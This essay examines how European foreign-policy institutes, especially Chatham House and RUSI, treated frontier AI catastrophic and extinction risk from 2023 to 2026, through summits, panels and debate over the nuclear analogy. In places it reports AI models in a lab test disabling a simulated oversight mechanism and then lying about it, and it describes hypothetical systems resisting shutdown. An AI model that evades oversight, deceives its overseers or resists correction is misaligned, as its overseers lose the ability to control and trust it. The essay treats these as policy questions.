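# How European foreign-policy institutes responded to frontier AI and catastrophic risk

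## What were Europe's foreign-policy institutes asked to take seriously?

Foreign-policy institutes are research organisations whose staff study wars, alliances, trade and diplomacy and write about them for politicians and officials. Governments have listened for generations to some of Europe's institutes, including Chatham House in London and the Stiftung Wissenschaft und Politik (SWP) in Berlin. In May 2023 leading scientists in artificial intelligence (AI) and the heads of companies that build the most capable systems warned that the technology could lead to human extinction. Five months later Britain hosted the first international summit on the dangers of such systems, at Bletchley Park, and Germany, France, the Netherlands, the United States and China signed its declaration.

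The warning combined several claims, and the evidence for them varies widely. A reader can accept that AI will help criminals write malicious code and still find extinction far-fetched. We therefore need to separate the claims before we can say what an institute thought of them.

### What the warning contained

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a 2023 paper on the subject concerns quite different models from a 2026 paper. A general-purpose model can draft a contract, write software and answer questions about chemistry, though nobody built it specifically for any of those jobs. In the autumn of 2023 the usual example was GPT-4, from the American company OpenAI. By the time *International AI Safety Report 2026* surveyed the field, drawing on more than 100 experts (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the examples included GPT-5 and Google's Gemini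 3 Pro.

Misuse is deliberate harmful use of an AI system by a person, group or state. The most serious case so far involves biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers released new models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. The tests did not show that the models would provide this help, and it remains hard to tell how much the need for materials still holds novices back.

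Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions. It can happen only if the system is able to undermine control, tends to do so, and has been deployed with enough access to cause harm. The tendency does not require malice. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place; when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. In a more worrying laboratory test, researchers gave models a goal to reach "at all costs", and the models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. Bengio and colleagues, using evidence published before December 2025, judged that AI systems at the time lacked the abilities for a real loss of control. They also found that experts disagreed about whether it would ever happen, with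 some calling it implausible and others taking extinction seriously as an outcome.

Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or the collapse of essential systems. Officials in the UK government's science office wrote *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* before the Bletchley summit, with help from more than 50 experts. The paper describes one way such harm could happen. A company gains a technical lead and exploits it until its model runs several key systems, such as power and payments, either directly or through other models. Poor safety, weak control and misuse then cause those systems to fail in unexpected ways.

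Existential risk is the chance of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's future. The officials described a self-improving system that acts in the physical world without human oversight, pursues its goal in a way that harms people, and avoids correction or shutdown. They added that the system would need to control something with very large effects, such as weapons or finance, and defeat whatever people did in response.

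These categories overlap but are not the same. A terrorist who used a chatbot to start a pandemic would cause a catastrophe without anyone losing control of a machine. Conversely, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) pointed out that an irreversible loss of control over some systems "is not necessarily catastrophic". The terms are also used loosely. The British officials defined existential risk as "human extinction or societal collapse", which includes a collapse from which people later recover. The stricter definition would count such a collapse as catastrophic but not existential.

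### From one sentence to a summit

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement. It says that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. According to the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, and the chief executives Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. No leader of Meta signed. Kersti Kaljulaid, a former president of Estonia, was the only former head of state the Center named.

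The sentence gives no mechanism, date, probability or remedy, and it does not mention loss of control. The organisers kept it short deliberately. In a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), they explained that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks and that a succinct text might open up discussion. This left a security analyst in London or Berlin with little to work with except the comparison to pandemics and nuclear war, which were familiar subjects. Many eminent people had signed the statement, but it gave no argument for placing AI beside those risks.

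The British officials' paper supplied some of the missing argument that autumn. The officials found insufficient evidence to rule out an existential threat from future frontier AI, and reported that many experts thought one "highly unlikely". Their paper also reproduces the probability yardstick used in British intelligence assessment, where "highly unlikely" means 10 to 20 per cent. They probably did not intend that number, since elsewhere they write of experts who see "very low likelihood". But a reader trained on the yardstick could take a phrase meant to reassure as odds of one in ten or worse.

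According to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), about 150 ministers, executives, academics and civil-society representatives met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries and the European Union wrote: "There is potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They named misuse and "issues of control" as sources of that harm, and were most concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. The declaration does not use the words "extinction" or "existential". Its claim was weaker than the one the scientists made in May, but it had the backing of governments, including those of the countries that host most of Europe's large institutes.

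Participants did discuss extinction, at a roundtable on loss of control chaired by Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for communications and information. *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), the UK government's publication of the chairs' summaries, includes her conclusions. The group held that current models "do not present an existential risk" and that it was unclear whether anyone could ever build systems that would substantially evade human control. But there was not enough evidence to rule out an existential threat from future models, and the group thought that restrictions, perhaps even a pause in some frontier development, might be suitable in the near term.

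Sceptics and believers could both honestly quote Teo's summary in support of their views, and at least one security analyst quoted only half of it, leaving out the sentence about future systems. Michael Frank, then a senior fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, wrote in CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* that after a year of "AI doomsayers" the delegates saw current systems as easy to control and no existential risk.

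The participants were firmer about misuse. Led by the Canadian minister François-Philippe Champagne, they agreed that GPT-4 and its equivalents already made attacks "slightly easier" for unsophisticated people, and that the danger would grow. The meaning of "existential" was disputed. A roundtable led by Marietje Schaake of Stanford University described the societal risks of known systems as "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights" and equality. In London that day, US Vice President Kamala Harris similarly asked whether losing a health plan because of a faulty algorithm was not existential for the patient.

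The summit also had practical results. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute (AISI, renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025) to test advanced models and study risks ranging from bias to loss of control. Participating companies agreed to support independent testing of their next models. Britain also commissioned Bengio to lead a scientific report, which became a series that includes the 2024 and 2026 surveys. Governments left harder ideas, such as requiring developers to prove a model safe before release, to later summits.

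### Seoul, Paris, New Delhi

The Seoul summit in May 2024 kept largely to Bletchley's subject, and sixteen AI companies signed voluntary safety commitments. The Paris summit in February 2025 was a different kind of meeting. About 60 signatories, including France, Germany, India and China, endorsed a statement calling for open, inclusive, ethical, safe and trustworthy AI. The United States and Britain did not sign, TRT World reported in *US puts Europe, China on notice over excessive AI regulation*. The British prime minister's spokesperson said only that Britain joins initiatives it judges to be in its national interest. The US vice president, JD Vance, told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry. Emmanuel Macron promoted €109 billion of investment in French AI projects, and Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, hoped to mobilise €200 billion for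 Europe. Amodei, who had signed the extinction statement, called the summit a "missed opportunity", partly because it had done too little to prepare for threats to safety.

In February 2026, 86 countries, this time including the United States, signed a statement in New Delhi that contained no concrete commitments to regulate AI, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026).

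On 9 November 2026, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) again gave frontier risk a text of its own. The Dutch government's version, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), describes the risks of frontier models as "inherently global" and beyond the power of any single state or company to manage. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral signed and promised shutdown mechanisms, which is effectively a promise about loss of control. CeSIA, a French safety group, objected that the call lacks enforcement power, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*.

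Institutes that wanted an official occasion to write about catastrophic risk therefore had good ones in late 2023 and late 2026. The large meetings in between offered other subjects, mainly investment and the dispute over regulation.

### The institutes and their readers

Chatham House, formally the Royal Institute of International Affairs, is a London institute founded in 1920. Companies, embassies and individuals pay to be members, and its researchers write for them as well as for governments.

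Two other London institutes concentrate on defence. The International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS) was founded in 1958 amid worry about nuclear weapons, and its best-known publication is *The Military Balance*, a yearly count of the world's armed forces. Much of its audience is defence ministries, officers and arms companies. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), in Whitehall, was founded in 1831 and writes for the armed forces, security officials and the police.

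The European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR) opened in 2007 and has offices in several capitals, including Berlin. Its researchers address policymakers across the EU and generally argue for a more united European foreign policy.

SWP has a more formal role. It advises the German parliament and federal government, gets most of its budget from the German state, and does not publish all of its advice.

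Their peers on the continent include the French Institute of International Relations (Ifri) and the EU Institute for Security Studies, both in Paris, and the Clingendael Institute in The Hague. Clingendael also trains diplomats, and the Institute for Security Studies is an EU agency.

None of these institutes holds a single view on AI. Chatham House expresses no opinions of its own and holds its authors responsible for theirs, so it is usually a mistake to write "Chatham House believes". A reader can establish who wrote or said something, and in what capacity. Staff output, meaning papers and comments by an institute's own researchers, is the best evidence of where the institute has put its time and expertise. Guest commentary, which outside authors write and the institute publishes without endorsing, shows that an editor found the argument worth printing. An event is weaker evidence still,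 because a speaker may have been invited so that others could dispute their views. Many events also run under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but forbids them to reveal who said it.

The Bletchley documents differ in status, which is easy to miss. Governments agreed the declaration. Britain published the chairs' summaries of the discussion expressly as host, not as its own policy, and the officials' paper on future risks is labelled "Not a statement of government policy". Only the declaration can therefore be cited as the British position. Similarly, a lecture by Bengio at a London institute would be evidence of his views rather than the institute's.

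### Four ways to respond

An institute's researchers could adopt the framing, translate it into familiar security terms, criticise it or leave it aside. A large institute may do all four in different papers, so these categories suit individual papers better than whole institutes.

An institute adopts the framing when its staff treat catastrophe, loss of control or extinction through AI as a real possibility and draw some policy conclusion from it. The evidence has to be a passage in their work with a recommendation that would change if the author left out the risk, so quoting the Bletchley Declaration in an opening paragraph does not qualify.

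Translation means discussing frontier models but replacing loss of control or mass harm with a more familiar threat, such as cyberattacks, an arms race with China or dependence on American suppliers. In his commentary, Frank noticed that the talk of cybersecurity at Bletchley seemed confined to non-state actors, whereas in Washington the worry was China, and he predicted that this rivalry would soon intrude. Translation can be good analysis, since states do steal from AI laboratories. To count as translation, a text must refer to the frontier-risk debate or its models, so an article on military drones that never mentions the debate does not qualify.

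A text counts as criticism here only if it argues that the attention to catastrophe is mistaken, exaggerated or harmful, for instance because extinction is too improbable to plan for or because the subject serves the companies that promote it. CSIS reported the charge from civil-society groups that powerful corporate interests had co-opted AI safety at Bletchley. A text that only discusses biased algorithms does not count as criticism.

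Leaving the matter aside is the hardest response to establish, because the evidence would be papers that do not exist. A researcher can only report finding nothing and list the websites and catalogues searched, the dates covered and the terms used. A search for "existential" alone would return Schaake's warning about democracy but miss a paper on "loss of control" and, at SWP, a German text on *Kontrollverlust*. Even a thorough search covers only what an institute has published. SWP's researchers may have briefed a ministry in private, and Chatham House may have discussed the subject at length in closed meetings with its members. Finding nothing therefore does not show that an institute ignored the subject.

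## Did Chatham House accept the Bletchley summit's focus on frontier risk?

Chatham House's researchers accepted frontier risk as a reason to hold a summit, but went little further. From 2023 to 2025 they wrote that governments should understand the most powerful models and try to govern them together. They did not say how likely they thought a catastrophe was, and they wrote mostly about who would write the rules. Both the fullest case for worrying about loss of control and the sharpest criticism of such worries came from guests, the first a speaker and the second an author.

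### The comment of October 2023

Olivia O'Sullivan directs the institute's programme on Britain's role in the world. In *AI Safety Summit* (O'Sullivan, 2023), written a month before the summit opened, she argued that Britain should take on a problem-solving role in AI governance. She described the summit as a response to worry about risks that "humans struggle to foresee".

Chatham House published a fuller statement, *The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance* (2023), on 26 October, the day Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced the AISI. It defines frontier risk as the concern that the most powerful models "could either be used for dangerous purposes or act in unanticipated ways". The first is misuse. The second is milder than loss of control, since a model can surprise its makers and still be easy to switch off, but the paper also mentions AI that might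 "evade human supervision once deployed". It attributes the warning about bioweapons to the British government and the one about supervision to unnamed "others". It does not use the words "extinction", "existential" or "catastrophe".

One sentence covers the sceptics, without naming any. They argue that the people who issue these warnings have not explained how the harm would happen in practice, and that the warnings draw attention away from jobs and discrimination. In a third complaint circulating that week, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote of an attempt at "regulatory capture", meaning that companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. ITPro's *Can the UK's AI Safety Summit succeed?* quotes him telling campaigners that if their "fear-mongering" succeeded, a few companies would end up controlling AI.

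The comment does not say whether the sceptics are right. It turns instead to people who, "regardless of broader disagreements", saw the summit as an opportunity to get the major powers and the companies to slow down, coordinate and control risks. Its case for meeting is that a few countries and laboratories build the technology, most of the world cannot see what they are doing, and the risks could reach everyone. That is a sound argument for cheap measures such as a good report on what AI can do, which a government could want without believing that AI could escape human control. It is much weaker support for slowing down, because a government would lose money and advantage by doing so and would accept those losses only if it took the warnings seriously.

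Much of the comment compares possible institutions. The writer reports doubts about a nuclear-style inspectorate and considers the International Civil Aviation Organization as another model. That organization monitors whether states regulate aviation to common standards. Under a similar system for AI, a small group of countries could agree minimum standards and then restrict trade in AI with all other countries. A longer-term hope was that the AISI might lead to something like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the expert body that advises governments on climate science.

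The scientific panel the writer hoped for did emerge, but not from the AISI. Governments backed a separate group of scientists under Yoshua Bengio, which Carnegie Endowment (2023) saw as a possible first step towards a permanent organisation. The writer's hope that the summit would produce a shared understanding of the major risks was less fully met. Countries signed a declaration, but Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* describes a "very polite but fundamental disagreement" at Bletchley between three analyses of the problem.

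The last test was momentum, meaning whether another AI power or a country of the Global South would host a later summit. South Korea, France and India all did, so the series succeeded by that measure. But frontier risk, which had justified the first summit, had become a minor item by the third.

Chatham House's other comment on the summit, *Balancing China’s role in the UK’s AI agenda*, covers Sunak's decision to invite China over the objections of his predecessor Liz Truss. This was a more familiar subject for a foreign-policy institute than the behaviour of AI models.

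### Bengio's case, and the panel's doubts

A week before the summit, O'Sullivan chaired an on-the-record event for members. She told the audience that Chatham House is not a technological research centre and sees technology as "fundamentally geopolitical". The views that follow are those of her five panellists, none of whom worked for the institute.

O'Sullivan asked Bengio what a frontier risk looks like in practice and why ordinary people should care. Bengio began with misuse. He said that AI systems could match the best programmers within a few years, which would help attackers break into computers, and that existing systems already made it easy to design toxic chemicals. He was especially worried about damage to whole systems, such as finance, democracy and the job market.

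He turned to loss of control only after that, and presented it as a consequence of a more general problem. According to the Chatham House transcript, he said that researchers did not yet know how to make an AI system reliably "behave as intended". He added that nobody expected to fix this within a year, and that competition between companies, and perhaps soon between countries, was making safety a lower priority.

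He proposed starting with national law because treaties take too long. He wanted governments to register the largest models and the computing power needed to train them. Training the next generation would cost about a billion dollars, so there were few companies to watch. A regulator would license these models and withdraw the licence from any that proved unsafe, much as American agencies can act against a bad drug or a faulty aircraft. The thresholds could be crude at first and become more precise as the science of testing improved.

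When Lara Turner, a student of cyber policy, asked about monitoring computing power, Bengio called it one of the most important rules a government could adopt. He said that about three companies could build the necessary chips, and that an official might notice an order for 20,000 of them and delay it for review. Bengio also wanted stricter liability, to scare companies into spending more on safety.

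He called these small steps, but the power to forbid a model was the most demanding proposal of the evening. It makes sense only if a model can be dangerous before anyone has chosen a use for it.

Francine Bennett was interim director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies how data and AI affect society. She thought the summit's focus was "a bit too narrow". She saw catastrophe as part of safety, but thought people also needed protection from the algorithms already in their lives, which British regulators probably lacked the capacity to supervise. She believed the country knew how to fix that problem and should get on with it. Before the summit, the institute had asked the government to define AI safety broadly enough to cover a self-driving car's crash or discrimination in sifting job applications, as well as malicious use. Bennett did not dispute Bengio's account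 of the frontier, and thought they wanted much the same results. When O'Sullivan asked whether everyday and catastrophic risks needed separate processes, she said no, because they were "very intertwined".

Jean Innes, chief executive of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, instead feared "us worrying so much about risk that we don't use these technologies". She mentioned hospitals that had used machine learning during the pandemic to see where demand was building. But she refused to choose between kinds of risk. When Katie O'Donovan of Google suggested that existing electoral law could cope with AI, Innes answered that the pace of change was extraordinary and that something really had changed.

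Zoe Kleinman, the BBC's technology editor, complained that the discussion turned to science fiction too quickly. She called existential threat "part of the story" but said more mundane harms would arrive before killer robots. She had just heard of a 14-year-old boy in trouble at school because his teachers thought ChatGPT had written his essay, and he had no obvious way to prove otherwise.

The most useful question came from an audience member, Christopher Townsend, who introduced himself as a private citizen. He said that we regulate banks so they don't fail and aircraft so they don't fall out of the sky, and asked what the big risk was with AI. Kleinman suggested unfair decisions and lost jobs. Bengio said the big short-term risk was terrorists and other bad actors using the systems. Bennett rejected the premise, saying that even cars have no single risk, since we want them not to crash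 but also want low emissions, good seatbelts and rules about parking. Nobody described how people might lose control of an AI system and what would happen next, though this was the best opportunity of the evening to do so.

### Nine essays and a journal article

In June 2024 Chatham House published its first collection on AI, *Artificial intelligence and the challenge for global governance* (Krasodomski, Gwagwa and colleagues, 2024). Most of its nine essays are by outside contributors from industry, government, civil society and academia, so the best guide to the thinking of the institute's staff is the foreword by its director, Bronwen Maddox, and the introduction by the editor, Alex Krasodomski.

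Maddox opens with Sunak using the Bletchley summit to interview Elon Musk, rather than with the summit's focus on frontier risk. To her, an elected leader putting questions to a businessman showed how much power had passed to technology companies. Krasodomski mentions human survival once, as something that "AI prophets" might promise or warn about, and observes that warnings of existential risk "have somewhat faded". He worries more that democracies will settle for regulating AI while authoritarian states build it.

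None of the essays is about loss of control. The contributors mention extinction, catastrophe and related ideas in passing, and treat them quite differently.

Elliot Jones comes closest to the Bletchley summit's concerns. He examines a proposal for an international AI laboratory modelled on CERN, the physics centre near Geneva. The laboratory could study the safety of frontier models, but it would need its own computers and privileged access to companies' systems to do so. Jones lists "catastrophic accidents" among the possible harms, but his case doesn't depend on them. He argues mainly that a laboratory would pool costs, produce public tests and reduce dependence on private firms. He also doubts that a laboratory would be enough, since some risks appear only once people use a system.

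Thomas Schneider, who chaired the Council of Europe committee that negotiated a treaty on AI and human rights, makes an argument in his essay that bears on Bengio's licensing plan, though he does not mention the plan. He points out that no country has a single "engine law". Governments regulate the machines that engines power, the people who operate them and the fuel, and he argues that they should treat AI in a similarly differentiated way. If all the danger lies in how AI is used, he is right, and licensing the model is clumsy. The analogy fits loss of control worst, because an engine on a test bench does not resist being switched off. Schneider concedes that AI systems, unlike engines, can evolve and learn, and that their creators sometimes do not understand what the systems do.

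Alek Tarkowski, who defends open-source AI, is openly hostile to the focus on frontier risk, though this is his own view and not the institute's. He calls most fears of AI risk "uncertain, extrapolated and exaggerated" and says they help a few companies cement their power. He considers this concentration of power a fundamental risk of AI, and says safety policies built on closed models make it worse.

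Brandon Jackson mentions extinction only as one of the fears that make the British public gloomy about technology, alongside job losses and the Post Office computer scandal. Mira Lane and Stacey King place "machine dominance" at one extreme of the forecasts and utopia at the other, and expect something in between. Kathleen Siminyu and Arthur Gwagwa write about the harm that Western and Chinese systems can do to African languages and values. Siminyu cites a test in which ChatGPT did poorly in Zulu compared with models built by native-language teams. None of this refutes the Bletchley agenda, since most of the contributors were concerned with other problems.

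In 2024 the institute's academic journal, *International Affairs*, published *Global AI governance*, an article by four outside scholars. Roberts, Hine, Taddeo and colleagues (2024) asked why stronger international rules were so hard to get. They blamed competition between states, the poor condition of international institutions and disagreement about which problems to put first. They preferred strengthening existing bodies, whose work overlaps, to founding ambitious new ones. The obstacles they identified would exist whether or not AI could cause a catastrophe, although a government that expected one might try harder to overcome them.

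### "Beyond hype", October 2025

Extinction came up again in the first minutes of a public event on 2 October 2025. Krasodomski, who was chairing, began with a new book by the American researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, which argues that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence. He contrasted it with the view of the psychologist Gary Marcus, who doubts that language models lead to superintelligence, and asked who was right. About half an hour later, when he turned to the audience, he said he would "spare" the panel the question of whether to side with Yudkowsky.

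In between, the transcript from Chatham House (2025) is mainly about reliability. Seraphina Goldfarb-Tarrant, head of safety at the AI company Cohere, said that the best models managed about 70 per cent on a standard test of airline and shopping tasks, and that few passengers would accept a 30 per cent chance of landing in the wrong city. Simon Biggs, a researcher at Anthropic, replied that a simple check or a human reviewer could often close the gap. He expected more and more tasks to be automated "until there is nothing left". Goldfarb-Tarrant disagreed, and also doubted that making models bigger would keep improving them as much as it had. Those percentages describe the models of autumn 2025 and are a poor guide to later ones.

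Goldfarb-Tarrant did not count herself among those who fear catastrophe, and she thought the loudest voices on both sides oversimplified. She also disliked the EU AI Act's use of the number of arithmetic operations in training to identify the most powerful models, because she thought this measure was a poor guide to risk and would soon be out of date. Bengio's 2023 registration scheme relied on much the same measure. Goldfarb-Tarrant still thought the EU was right to legislate, because market pressure and the public good do not always coincide.

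Krasodomski closed by asking the audience to consider where they would tolerate a system that fails one time in twenty. This is a good question, particularly for AI in wars or fragile political systems, which he mentioned. But it concerns how often a tool does its job badly, which is very different from Yudkowsky's question about loss of control, where a system would competently pursue the wrong goal.

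### Does frontier risk distract from present harms?

Bennett argued that a government can forget ordinary harms while thinking about extraordinary ones. This is plausible, and we can partly check it against what lawmakers did.

European lawmakers completed rules on discrimination, surveillance and rights in the months after Bletchley, while the debate about extinction continued. The Council of Europe adopted its AI convention on 17 May 2024, and EU governments approved the AI Act four days later. The Act has safeguards for high-risk uses and for some general-purpose models, so one law can deal with both. Work on the two texts had begun long before the summit, which makes them only limited evidence that attention to frontier risk did not displace other concerns.

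Britain is a harder test of whether frontier risk took ministers' time away from everyday harm, because both the summit and the regulators Bennett had in mind were British. After Bletchley she said that effective governance needed legislation behind it, PoliticsHome reported. Bengio had asked for legislation too. Two years later Krasodomski told his audience that the country had been promised an AI bill but that nobody knew what it would contain. If ministers had put frontier risk ahead of everyday harm, Britain should have had a licensing law for frontier models by then, but it had none, and neither issue had won ministers' time.

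Discrimination fell down the agenda in 2025 mostly because of politics. Tess Buckley of the trade body techUK asked the panel about the "securitisation of safety", after the AISI had replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name. Goldfarb-Tarrant said that some topics, such as misinformation and discrimination, had become unpopular with governments. Krasodomski offered "safety is woke?" as a summary, and she agreed. But she also thought the new label had helped by bringing together people who worried about the future and people who worried about cybercrime today. At the Paris summit that February, investment and hostility to regulation had crowded out discussion of both extinction and discrimination.

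Another charge is that companies promote frightening scenarios out of self-interest. At the 2023 event Meg Davis, a professor at Warwick, asked about the industry's part in framing the summit around "frontier AI". Kleinman answered that technology companies always lobby to shape the rules, and that following rules also lets them disclaim responsibility later. Licensing could protect large firms from small competitors, as LeCun and Tarkowski feared. But a warning that suits a company can still be true. The companies also didn't all take the same position. Google's representative on the panel warned against thinking "only in existential terms", and LeCun worked for Meta. The liability Bengio demanded would have cost developers money.

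The objection that catastrophic risk distracts from present harms is therefore right about scarce time and staff. A summit has limited hours, and a declaration on catastrophic risk does not give a regulator the engineers it lacks. But what happened in 2025 does not fit the claim that this distraction explains why governments did so little about present harms.

### Do the warnings lack a pathway?

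The complaint in the October 2023 comment that nobody had outlined how the harm would occur was too strong even when it was published. British officials had already sketched two routes to disaster in their paper for the summit, though critics could fairly say that both included many unproven steps.

The steps are now much clearer for misuse. Biggs told the 2025 audience that criminals were using AI to find people's weak points and defraud them on a scale they could not have managed alone. Goldfarb-Tarrant explained why criminals might use AI successfully before ordinary businesses do. An airline cannot tolerate frequent errors, whereas a fraudster loses little if some messages fail. This reasoning applies well to cybercrime but probably less well to biological weapons, since an attacker needs materials and laboratory skill, and mistakes are expensive and dangerous. The extra safeguards that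 developers added against biological misuse in 2025 were a precaution and do not prove that the danger is real.

The objection is strongest for loss of control. At the members' event, Bengio gave a reason for worry, that nobody can reliably build a system that does what its makers intend, but he did not describe a chain of events. Neither does the argument of Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, as the Blavatnik School of Government summarises it. He argues that people have for the first time deliberately set out to make something cleverer than themselves, and that they look likely to succeed. A defender can reply that it is unfair to demand a step-by-step account, because no one can predict the moves of a cleverer opponent. I would accept that reply as far as the details are concerned.

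The general course still has to be specified, and by 2026 Bengio's international team had done so by naming three conditions: ability, tendency and access. Evidence can now count for or against each one. The laboratory tests in which models disabled their oversight are evidence about tendency, and the spread of AI agents that act in the world is evidence about access. The team judged that systems at the time still lacked the ability, but ability changes fastest of the three, so that judgement may not hold for later models.

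The objection now applies mainly to the last steps of the pathway, between a system escaping supervision and defeating everything people do in response. Those steps remain conjecture, and extinction depends on them, so it is still reasonable to ask for a pathway to extinction. But the evidence no longer supports the claim that there is no pathway to serious harm.

### Translation, with guests on either side

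Of the four responses, translation best describes the institute's staff output. The 2023 comment recasts frontier risk as a problem of weak international institutions and of Britain's standing between larger powers. The 2024 staff contributions recast it as a problem of technology companies' power. The proposal for an IPCC-like body comes closest to adoption, because the body would, among other things, tell governments how large the risks are. But none of the comment's recommendations depend on its clause about AI that evades supervision.

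Chatham House's attention to frontier risk changed more than its approach. In October 2023 a comment and an evening's discussion were explicitly about the danger from frontier models. By June 2024 the warning had faded, and in October 2025 it was used to open a conversation about something else. Five months later, in March 2026, the institute published a paper on AI crises. Guests such as Tarkowski criticised the warnings, and Bengio argued for them. Staff gave both a platform and took neither side. O'Sullivan did ask Bengio what a frontier risk looks like in practice, but when he reached loss of control, she next asked what he wanted from the summit.

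## Is advanced AI comparable to nuclear weapons?

Four months before Bengio spoke at Chatham House, the institute published a much blunter verdict on the extinction warning. The warning's comparison of AI with nuclear war made the subject easier to approach for security specialists, many of whom had spent their careers on arms control. Someone who makes the comparison may mean that AI could do as much harm as nuclear weapons, that governments could control it with similar tools, or that rival states would agree to control it for similar reasons. Any of these claims can be true while the others are false. A 2023 Chatham House comment and a 2026 RUSI commentary reached opposite conclusions partly because they focused on different claims.

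### The case against the comparison

In June 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI held up the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a model for AI during a world tour, according to the Singapore institute RSIS (2023). The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, also supported an agency of that kind. *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (Afina and Lewis, 2023) was Chatham House's response to the proposal. Patricia Lewis headed Chatham House's International Security Programme, and Yasmin Afina has since worked at UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute.

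Afina and Lewis argued that states accepted nuclear controls because Hiroshima and Nagasaki had made the danger known and measurable. Fear of nuclear war then helped to produce the IAEA in 1957 and later the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most states renounce nuclear weapons. For AI, they saw "no hard scientific evidence of an existential and catastrophic risk". They thought that relying too much on AI in essential infrastructure could make a country vulnerable but would not threaten humanity's survival. They also argued that hypothetical dangers were drawing attention away from documented harm to ethnic minorities and people in developing countries. They still wanted the larger risks examined step by step as evidence came in, and warned that moving too fast to control AI could also do harm.

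The rest of Afina and Lewis's argument is technical. Nuclear weapons require special materials such as plutonium or highly enriched uranium. These are hard to obtain, and inspectors can detect tiny traces of them, so controlling the materials also controls the weapons. AI, by contrast, is essentially software with uses everywhere, and open-source models spread it further. Afina and Lewis concluded that it would be difficult, if not impossible, to contain, and that IAEA-style inspection would therefore fail.

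They preferred other models. A regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration could oversee the staged release of AI products, with audits and risk assessments. They also recommended studying the EU laboratory that checks genetically modified food, and the rules on gene editing. Internationally, they wanted a scientific body like the IPCC, or a larger role for the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that regularly revises the world's radio regulations.

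This is criticism rather than translation. Because Lewis was a senior staff member, it is the clearest exception to the neutrality that Chatham House's researchers otherwise kept.

Afina and Lewis hold AI to a higher standard of evidence than nuclear weapons. Hiroshima proved that one bomb can destroy a city, but not that a war could end humanity. For that, they rely on calculations that fewer than 100 nuclear weapons could destroy the conditions for human habitation. These calculations at least start from measured quantities, such as the weapons' energy, whereas no comparable model links an AI training run to extinction. The evidence for nuclear extinction is therefore better, though it too comes from models rather than experience.

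The drug-regulator idea has a different weakness. A regulator who acts when a company releases a product would catch many faulty chatbots and some dangerous ones, but loss of control could begin before release, with a model the company uses only internally. Bengio also used drug regulation as an example when he explained his licensing plan that October, so people who disagreed about extinction risk could still want fairly similar regulators.

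### Browne's case for a ban

In June 2026, as he retired from the House of Lords, Des Browne argued that superintelligence is a threat on the scale of nuclear war in a guest commentary for RUSI, *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*. Browne was Britain's defence secretary from 2006 to 2008 and worked for years on reducing nuclear dangers. He is vice-chair of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, chairs the European Leadership Network and advises ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, according to his RUSI contributor's page, *Lord Des Browne*. The article recommends the same policy as ControlAI without mentioning his role there, though this does not weaken his reasoning. A peer told the Lords in January 2026 that more than 100 British parliamentarians backed ControlAI's campaign, according to Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026).

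Browne's main point is that a nuclear weapon is an instrument, not an agent. It cannot improve itself, copy itself or resist a shutdown, and he expects a superintelligent system to be able to do all three. A country that built one would hand control of the weapon "to the weapon itself". He adds that people have only narrowly avoided nuclear disaster, even with the weapons under human command and a good deal of luck.

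The distinction exposes a gap in the nuclear comparison that Afina and Lewis did not discuss. Deterrence works on leaders who fear retaliation, but it would not obviously restrain a machine that has escaped its owners' control. Browne describes what such a system could do, but that is only part of the case that it would. Bengio's international team treated the tendency to undermine control as a separate condition that needs its own evidence.

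Browne cites the Trinity test of July 1945, the first nuclear explosion. In his account, some scientists had worried that the bomb might ignite the atmosphere and destroy the planet. They did the calculation, found the reaction extraordinarily unlikely and went ahead. Today's AI scientists, he writes, "are telling us the opposite", because they see no technical means of controlling a system more intelligent than people.

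The opposite of the Trinity result would be a calculation showing that disaster was likely, and nobody has done one for superintelligence. The physicists had a narrow question about nuclear reactions in air and the theory to answer it, while AI researchers have no equations that predict whether a future system will resist correction. So the example is not evidence about the odds, but it does support the rule that people who propose to risk everyone's life should first show that the risk is negligible. Browne's ban would apply that rule. He joined more than 800 prominent people in calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is public consent and a scientific consensus that it can be safe.

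He wants Britain to ban the development of superintelligence at home and then assemble a coalition of states to ban it everywhere. He argues that the AISI cannot do this because it only does research and tests models that companies submit voluntarily. He does not explain how a court would recognise superintelligence before anyone had built it, or how coalition members would check on one another.

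### Is the harm on the same scale?

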